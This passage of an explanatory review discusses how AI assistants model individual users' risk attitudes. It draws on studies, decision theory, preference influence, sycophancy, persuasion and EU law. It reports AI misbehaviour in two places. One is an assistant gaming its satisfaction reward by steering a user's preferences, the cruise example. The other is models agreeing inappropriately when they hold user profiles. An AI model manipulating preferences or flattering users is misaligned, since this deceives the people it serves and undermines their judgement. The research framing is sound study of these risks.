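Correlations avoid this problem, because they measure whether the people predicted to score higher than others actually do. Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies of "digital twins", language models that each received a large set of one person's earlier answers. The twins' new answers correlated with the real person's at only about 0.2 on average, so they explained about 4% of the differences between people. The readers in the German risk surveys, who had only a few sentences from each stranger, reached 0.27. Their task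 was probably easier, because they were judging a single trait and had an explanation of the rating they were guessing. Still, a large set of someone's earlier answers evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions of their new ones.

### A few numbers for each user

Instead of describing Tom in words, developers can represent him by a short list of numbers inside a reward model. A personalised reward model keeps most of the training shared and adds a small vector for each user. One common design works like this:

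1. Developers collect comparisons between answers from many people, and record who made each one.
2. They train a shared network to describe every answer x by a few features f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. At the same time, they learn a weight w for each feature and each user.
3. When a new user arrives, they leave the shared network alone and estimate only that user's weights from a few comparisons.
4. The system scores new answers with these weights and offers the one with the highest score.

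The score of an answer for user u is

r(u, x) = w₁ · f₁(x) + w₂ · f₂(x) + …

The chance that u prefers one answer to another then follows from their scores by the noisy-rational formula, here with β = 1.

Suppose there are only two features, warnings about possible delays and length. Each is 1 if the answer has it and −1 if it doesn't, and each of Tom's weights is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The table shows what the system learns from three comparisons:

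| Tom's choice | Probability that he likes warnings | Probability that he likes short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| A long answer with warnings over a short one without | 74% | 26% |
| A short answer with warnings over a long one without | 98% | 50% |
| A short answer with warnings over a long one with warnings | 98% | 88% |

After the first comparison, the system leans towards a wrong estimate of the person's taste in length, because the answer with warnings happened to be the long one. The second comparison corrects this, and the third, in which only length differs, removes most of the remaining uncertainty. If the long answer had always been the one with warnings, no number of comparisons would have separated the person's taste in length from their taste in warnings.

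The more features there are, the more comparisons the system needs. With ten yes-or-no tastes there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of user, and one choice between two answers can at best halve the possibilities. The system therefore needs at least ten comparisons to tell all of them apart, even if users never make mistakes. The features also limit what the system can learn about a user. If none of the earlier users cared about stairs, the network may have no feature for stairs, and then no setting of the weights can represent Tom's bad knee.

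Chen and colleagues used a closely related design. They trained a network on choices between gambles, with 200 numbers representing each participant, and those numbers raised its accuracy by about three percentage points. Giving an ordinary network each participant's identification number didn't help, so the gain came from learning a representation of the person.

But a network that received the answers to 11 demographic questions, about age, income and religion among other things, did just as well. This seems to contradict the finding that demographic facts predict risk attitude poorly. One explanation is that 11 answers together nearly identify someone among 1,205 people, so the network may have used them partly to recognise participants it had already seen.

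Chen and colleagues suggest adding a vector for each new person and adjusting only that vector, as in step 3, but their tests covered people whose choices the network had already been trained on. They also tried to make up for scarce data with artificial choices. When they replaced half of 10,000 training choices with artificial ones, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.5%. With 50,000 choices, it fell only from 69.3% to 68.7%. The artificial choices came from an older kind of generator, not a language model, but the drop in accuracy is still a reason not to assume that simulated people can stand in for real ones.

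### Risk attitude as a test

A language model with no information about its user still has to act when a decision involves risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 100 people in three tasks: steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. They recorded how dangerous each participant thought the situation was and how boldly the participant then acted. Together, the two measures distinguish people who like risk from people who fail to see it.

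Five of the six models kept almost the same rank for boldness from task to task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. People ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the human average. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback pulls models towards a consensus.

Sample size could explain part of this clustering. Six people drawn from a bell curve will, on average, cover only about half as wide a range as 100 people drawn from the same curve. The models also weren't asked to imitate anyone, so the study describes how an assistant might behave by default. That default would suit people in the middle better than people at either end.

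Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, made a larger human comparison and also tried to create different personalities. Their task is a foraging game that 764 people had played. The player picks one of nine locations. Locations further out have larger rewards and a higher chance of a predator attack, which players have to learn from experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player forages for 60 rounds with a partner, and the pair goes to the midpoint of their two choices.

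The researchers first ran 100 copies of Llama 3.3 70B with only the instructions. Then they ran 800 copies with a persona, a short description of someone who avoids risk, is neutral about it or seeks it:

| Players | Average location when alone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 1.36 |
| Model without personas | 4.26 | 0.70 |
| Model with personas | 5.48 | 1.89 |
| Averse persona only | 3.11 | 0.88 |
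| Neutral persona only | 4.45 | 0.52 |
| Risk-seeking persona only | 7.18 | 0.60 |

Without personas, the model was more cautious than people and about half as varied. With personas, the agents were more varied than people, but the extra variety came mostly from differences between three clusters. Within the neutral and risk-seeking clusters, the agents behaved much alike. A persona therefore works rather like one of the stereotypes in Rich's librarian program. It puts a user in roughly the right region, but two people with the same label get nearly the same predictions.

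The agents also responded to a partner differently from people, even though their average results looked human. In both groups, bold and cautious partners moved towards each other, but the bold partner moved more among people and the cautious one moved more among the agents. People adjusted to the gap between themselves and their partner about five times as strongly as the agents did. They also responded to the partner's latest move, while the agents showed no detectable response to it. A developer who used these agents to simulate how Tom would react to a bolder assistant could predict the outcome correctly but get each step towards it wrong.

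Okada and colleagues tested just one model and didn't try to copy any of the 764 people, so their study can't show how well a language model would reproduce a particular person's choices. The obvious next test is to give a model one player's early rounds, have it predict the later ones, and compare its predictions with those based on a fitted risk parameter and on the average player.

### Setting a risk attitude precisely

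Personas give only crude control, so Wang, Li and Chen (2025) looked for a finer method in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They gave several small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. With a plain prompt, all of them scored as average. One model's score rose from 22.7 to 44.6 when the prompt encouraged boldness and fell to 15.9 when it encouraged caution. Prompts could move a model's score in the intended direction, but could not set it to a chosen value.

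Wang and colleagues used an imagined user's target utility function to choose between pairs of gambles, then trained the model on these choices. This changed the model's risk attitude more reliably than prompts or examples did. In practice, a developer would survey Tom, estimate the exponent in his utility function, use the function to make thousands of choices on his behalf, and train the assistant to copy them.

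This combines an explicit model of the person with the breadth of a language model, which can interpret things no formula covers, such as a hotel's cancellation policy. But the assistant also learns the formula's mistakes. Those thousands of choices contain no more information about Tom than the survey did, so if the exponent estimated from the survey is wrong, the training would only make the assistant err more consistently. For gambles with stated odds, the developer could skip the training and use the formula itself.

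### When the agent chooses for its user

An assistant that buys, books and subscribes on someone's behalf can change what that person ends up with, even if each choice is reasonable. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied this using the Facebook records of 1,000 people. They repeatedly gave the language model GPT-4o two pages that a person followed and asked which to recommend. GPT-4o did this both as a generic agent, with no information about the person, and as a personalised agent, with their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates.

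Because the person followed both pages, neither choice was wrong. The researchers compared the pattern across 50 such choices with random picks from each pair. Both agents favoured popular pages, which made people's choices less distinctive. The shift was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

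A good predictor will tend to narrow people's choices in this way. Suppose 60% of the films Tom watches are thrillers, 30% are comedies and 10% are documentaries. An agent that always picks a thriller matches his choice of genre 60% of the time. One that picks genres in the same proportions as Tom matches it only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If developers reward the agent for each correct prediction, it will learn to pick only thrillers for him. To preserve his mix of genres, they would have to judge whole lists of films instead of one film at a time.

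The second study is closer to an assistant with a long-term memory. In it, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of each person's ChatGPT history, and the generic agent again had no information about them. The generic agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own.

The personalised agent erred in the other direction, with picks that were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own. It may have treated whatever stood out in someone's conversations as a guide to everything they like. For example, someone who once asked for help with a talk on medieval bridges might still want to watch a popular comedy. The personalised agent's lists also covered a narrower range of topics than the generic agent's.

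In this study, the memory made the agent's choices more individual, but not in the same way as the person's. Distinctiveness and range are properties of a whole list, so an agent could match a person on both without picking any film the person would have chosen. To check whether an assistant's memory is accurate, a developer should compare its picks with the person's own, item by item, and include a version with somebody else's memory as a control.

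Chat histories are also an unrepresentative sample of a person's life. Tom may ask an assistant about visas and insurance but never mention the films he watches with his sister. A summary of those conversations would describe an anxious traveller. The assistant might use it to help with his next flight, but could learn little from it about how he wants to spend a Saturday evening.

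## When is it wrong to model or follow an individual partner?

An assistant could predict every one of Tom's choices and still treat him badly. Suppose it knows that he would refuse a coin toss that pays $130 on heads and costs $100 on tails. It could decline for him, tell him that the toss gains $15 on average, or override him and accept. The right response depends partly on whether his caution is a preference or a mistake.

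### Is caution a taste or an error?

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The theory represents a person's caution as a curve in their utility function. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two interpretations of that curve. If utility measures how much Tom values money, then refusing the toss is rational only if each extra dollar matters less to him. If utility is a set of numbers that summarises consistent preferences, his refusal helps to define the curve and can't be a mistake by itself. Thoma finds that AI designers usually assume the first interpretation.

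Some common preferences fit no curve at all. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a famous pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953:

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | The safer option |
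| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | The riskier option |

Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. The first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be below 1.1. The second requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

Some philosophers call these preferences irrational, and others redescribe the options, for instance by counting disappointment as part of an outcome. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Risk and Rationality* explains, the philosopher Lara Buchak rejects both replies and gives up expected utility instead. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational choice has three ingredients: utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

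value = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. With more outcomes, each further improvement is weighted by r applied to the chance of doing at least that well.

A cautious person might have r(p) = p². If Tom has this risk function and values every dollar equally, the coin toss is worth −100 + 0.25 × 230 = −42.5 to him, so he refuses. The same function fits the Allais choices if x is 2. In the first choice, the certain million is then worth 1 and the riskier option 0.99. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.012 and the riskier one 0.02. On Buchak's view, Tom can know the odds, value every dollar equally and still refuse the toss without making an error.

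Prospect theory also uses such weights, but to describe people, and many researchers regard the weights as a bias. A fitted weight could be the same under either theory, so it wouldn't show whether Tom cares especially about bad outcomes or misjudges how likely they are.

| View | What Tom's refusal means | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with utility as the value of money to Tom | An error, unless extra money matters less and less to him | Inform him, or override him if he asked only for the best average result |
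| Expected utility, with utility as a summary of his choices | A preference | Comply |
| Buchak's theory | A legitimate concern with bad outcomes | Comply |
| Prospect theory, with the weights as a bias | Possibly a misjudged chance or an exaggerated loss | Inform him, then comply if he still refuses |

The assistant can usually inform Tom first and comply if he doesn't change his mind. This takes little of his time and suits all of these views fairly well. It works less well for someone who wishes they were bolder, since they may refuse again and regret it.

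Tom's reason for valuing safety also matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly gambles her retirement savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have paid. She has lost something she values if she minds the risk itself, but not if caution is only her strategy for getting money.

They also distinguish assistants that represent a person from tools for getting results. A representative, such as a lawyer or personal assistant, should act as the client would. They put travel agents in the second group, so an assistant that only finds flights may have more freedom than one that writes to Tom's colleagues in his name.

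People who choose on someone else's behalf have no agreed rule for how much risk to take. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three positions: the chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the other person's. Buchak favours deferring when the other person's attitude is known, and otherwise using the most cautious reasonable attitude. That default would protect cautious strangers but would repeatedly turn down gambles that bolder ones wanted.

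### When everyone's caution adds up

Even if it is right to follow one person's caution, following everyone's can lead to a worse total outcome. This raises what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whether a machine acts for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice or for the designer or regulator who settles thousands of such choices at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to either of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many thoughtful people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

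Now suppose that a designer has to set one policy for many independent cases. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one falls quickly:

| Number of cases | Saved by the safe policy | Average saved by the risky policy | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

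Thoma argues that insisting on the safe policy across 100 cases would be unreasonable. Buchak's cautious person would agree, though the same attitude to risk leads them to prefer the safe option in a single case. With r(p) = p², they value a single risky rescue at only 0.75 lives, less than the one life the safe option is certain to save. But they value the set of 100 risky rescues at about 141 lives, compared with 100 for the safe policy.

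The best argument for following individuals is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and a company shouldn't impose one answer on them. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices they would never have made. The main argument for the designer's view is that designers decide all the cases together, and they would have to ignore deaths they can foresee to follow each user's caution. Thoma doesn't think sharing responsibility avoids the conflict, because the machine still has to follow one policy or the other.

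The designer's argument is weaker than the table suggests, because it depends on the cases being independent and the risky option being clearly better. If the same software fault determines whether every risky rescue fails, the chance of doing worse stays at 50% however many cases there are. If the chance of saving three people were 34%, the risky policy would save 102 people on average in 100 cases, but it would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the safe policy.

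It also matters whether anyone receives the combined total. Suppose 1,000 travellers each choose a 50% chance of 130 points over a sure 50. Their combined score will almost certainly be higher than if they had all taken the sure points, but nobody receives that score, and about 500 of them will get nothing. The total does matter for a rescue service, whose purpose is to save as many people as it can. This suggests letting partners set the risk attitude for decisions that mainly affect themselves, and setting a common standard where other people bear the risk.

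Thoma discusses adjustable risk settings of this kind. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that the settings need limits, since a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. So far, the case for such settings rests more on arguments than on user trials.

When a person makes the same small choice repeatedly, the assistant can present all the choices together. Tom might refuse a single tight connection but agree to take them for a year if he sees how many hours he would save and how often he would be stranded.

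### When the machine can change what people want

Following Tom's wants is also a problem if the assistant can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual mathematics of decisions to this case. In place of one reward function, it has a family of them,

R_θ(s, a, s′), with one function for each θ in a set Θ

and θ can change over time, partly because of what the machine does. The same action can therefore be good by the person's old wants and bad by the new ones.

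Suppose an assistant plans a weekend trip for Tom each month for a year, and its reward is his satisfaction with each trip, from 0 to 10. He likes remote walking trips, which are hard to arrange well, and rates them at 6. The assistant could instead push cruises. He would rate the first two at 3, then come to love them and rate the remaining ten at 9.

| Plan for the year | Total by his wants at the time | Total by his original wants |
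|---|---|---|
| Twelve walking trips | 72 | 72 |
| Twelve cruises | 96 | 36 |

An assistant trained on Tom's ratings will learn to push cruises, even if nobody intends it, because changing his preferences is the easiest way to please him.

Judging everything by what he originally wanted would remove the incentive, but it would also penalize an assistant for introducing him to opera, even if it became a lasting pleasure. Forbidding all influence is impractical too, because even an honest recommendation can change someone's taste. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to use.

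One approach is to design the AI to ask people how they would like to change. Tom might welcome help in becoming less anxious about airports, but not in becoming fonder of cruises. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, defends a blueprint for AI advisers that emphasises a person's aspirations and identity over time. The philosopher Queloz had objected that the blueprint neglected the worst danger, that someone with more power could use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang replies that the blueprint would rule out outside interference if people honoured it, but a company that profits from cruises may have little reason to do so.

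### Does knowing the user increase flattery?

The easiest way to please someone may be to agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They first checked whether people's ratings reward sycophancy. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the Community Alignment dataset, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right.

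The exceptions depended on the dataset. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 percentage points in favour of agreeable answers in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but 2.3 points against them in Community Alignment. Training on satisfaction can therefore reward flattery, depending on who gives the ratings and what they are asked.

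The researchers then tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message was written to get the model to agree with a claim it should not simply accept. Before some messages, the model saw a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long conversation, or both. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of the majority of human graders in 92% of the 299 examples checked.

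| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about maths and science, no profile | −1.45 |
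| Somebody else's profile | Little change |

The last row is a control with swapped profiles, which most studies of cooperation lack. It shows that adding a profile doesn't increase agreement much unless the profile fits the user. However, the messages were written for particular users, so the right profile may also have made a claim look better supported.

The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so knowing the user doesn't inevitably cause it. The test used invented profiles, so it doesn't measure how often models flatter real people.

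Other studies found similar effects, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, which may have built poor profiles. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models with randomly generated personas. Personal information made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role.

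Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for correction. Their results without a profile show roughly how much withholding it would help, but they didn't test whether a system can recognise those tasks. Withholding the whole profile would also remove information the machine needs to correct someone. For example, an assistant can tell Tom that the airport has opened more security lanes only if it knows he still expects a queue.

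### Does it increase persuasion?

The evidence on persuasion is more divided. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 64%. But according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), such work compared GPT-4, given demographic information, with human debaters. If so, the figure includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people even without personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* adds that other large studies found little benefit from targeting individuals over a strong general message.

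*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than general ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. An AI with a poor model of someone may therefore be less persuasive than one with no model, and improving the model could make it more dangerous.

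These tests mostly use single messages or short conversations. An assistant that works with Tom for years could learn which arguments persuade him by trying them. It could also influence him in less obvious ways, such as by choosing which flights he sees first.

### Who else can use the model?

A parameter that helps an assistant serve Tom can help someone else exploit him. In the earlier example, missing a flight lowered Tom's utility by 800 points and Nadia's by 200. A flexible ticket that removes a 5% risk of missing it is worth 40 points to Tom and 10 to Nadia. If the ticket costs the equivalent of 15 points, Tom's assistant should buy it. But an airline that knew his parameter could charge him the equivalent of nearly 40 points, and he would gain almost nothing from buying it.

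Keeping the model on Tom's phone makes this harder. The phone can do the partial pooling using population figures sent by a company, so Tom doesn't have to send his data anywhere. This protects him from a leak at the company, but not from dishonest software on the phone. His purchases also reveal his preferences. If his assistant always buys the flexible ticket, the airline can raise the price until the assistant stops buying it.

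The assistant can also infer less. If it offers everyone a ride across the terminal, it doesn't need to know that Tom has a bad knee. More generally, an inference that couldn't change any decision only creates a risk.

Errors cause a different kind of harm when the starting estimate comes from a group. In the Global Preference Survey, women scored on average 0.17 standard deviations below men on risk taking. Suppose a bank's assistant uses partial pooling and starts from separate averages for men and women. If a man and a woman got the same score on a task with a reliability of 0.25, the assistant would still rate the woman 0.13 standard deviations more cautious. If their scores kept matching, the gap would shrink to about 0.03 after twelve comparable tasks. But if the assistant shows women only cautious investments, it will never observe the choices that would correct its estimate.

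Using one starting estimate for both sexes would avoid this with almost no loss of accuracy, since a difference of that size explains less than 1% of the variation in the scores. The assistant should also occasionally offer options it currently predicts the partner won't like.

### What EU law requires

European Union law allows a company to fit a model to a person under certain conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their preferences, health, behaviour and economic situation. Estimating Tom's individual parameters is clearly profiling, so the company needs a legal basis, such as his consent or a contract that requires it. The company must tell him what it uses the data for and collect no more than that purpose needs. He can ask to see the data, correct errors and, in many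 cases, have it erased. He can also stop any profiling for direct marketing.

Stricter rules cover data about health, religion, political opinions and other sensitive matters. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules can also apply to data that reveal such facts indirectly. An assistant that infers from Tom's slow walks between gates that he has a bad knee may therefore need his explicit consent.

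The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Booking a flight would rarely count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The restriction could therefore also apply to a company that sold risk scores based on people's travel habits, if its customers relied heavily on the scores.

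The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Tom's dread of missed flights is not one of these weaknesses, and an overpriced ticket is probably not significant harm, so the Act may not cover the airline in the example, though consumer law might. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions from faces or voices at work and in schools, which affects workshop robots and algebra tutors.

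Systems in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, always count as high-risk if they profile people. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, but those duties don't apply yet.

### Letting partners see and edit the model

A legal right to see the data is useful only if Tom can understand them. He could check a statement such as "you would pay about $40 to avoid a 5% risk of missing a flight", but he would learn nothing from a list of 200 numbers from a neural network. Models with interpretable parameters therefore have a practical advantage, even if they predict no better than the alternatives.

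The effect of an edit should depend on which part of the model it changes. If Tom changes how much he minds a late arrival, the assistant should normally accept this as an instruction, because he has authority over his own wants. If he says he never forgets announcements, the assistant should treat this as evidence to weigh against what it has seen, since people don't always know their own limits. If he enters a higher figure for the security queue than the airport reports, the assistant should show him the airport's figures.

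Editing has weaknesses too. How people describe their attitude to risk is a poor predictor of which gambles they accept, so a slider from "cautious" to "bold" could make the model worse. Asking users to choose between concrete options, such as two real itineraries, would probably work better. An editable profile also gives a machine that flatters Tom a fuller account of how he likes to see himself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test whether inappropriate agreement falls when users can inspect and correct their profiles, but their method could be adapted to find out.
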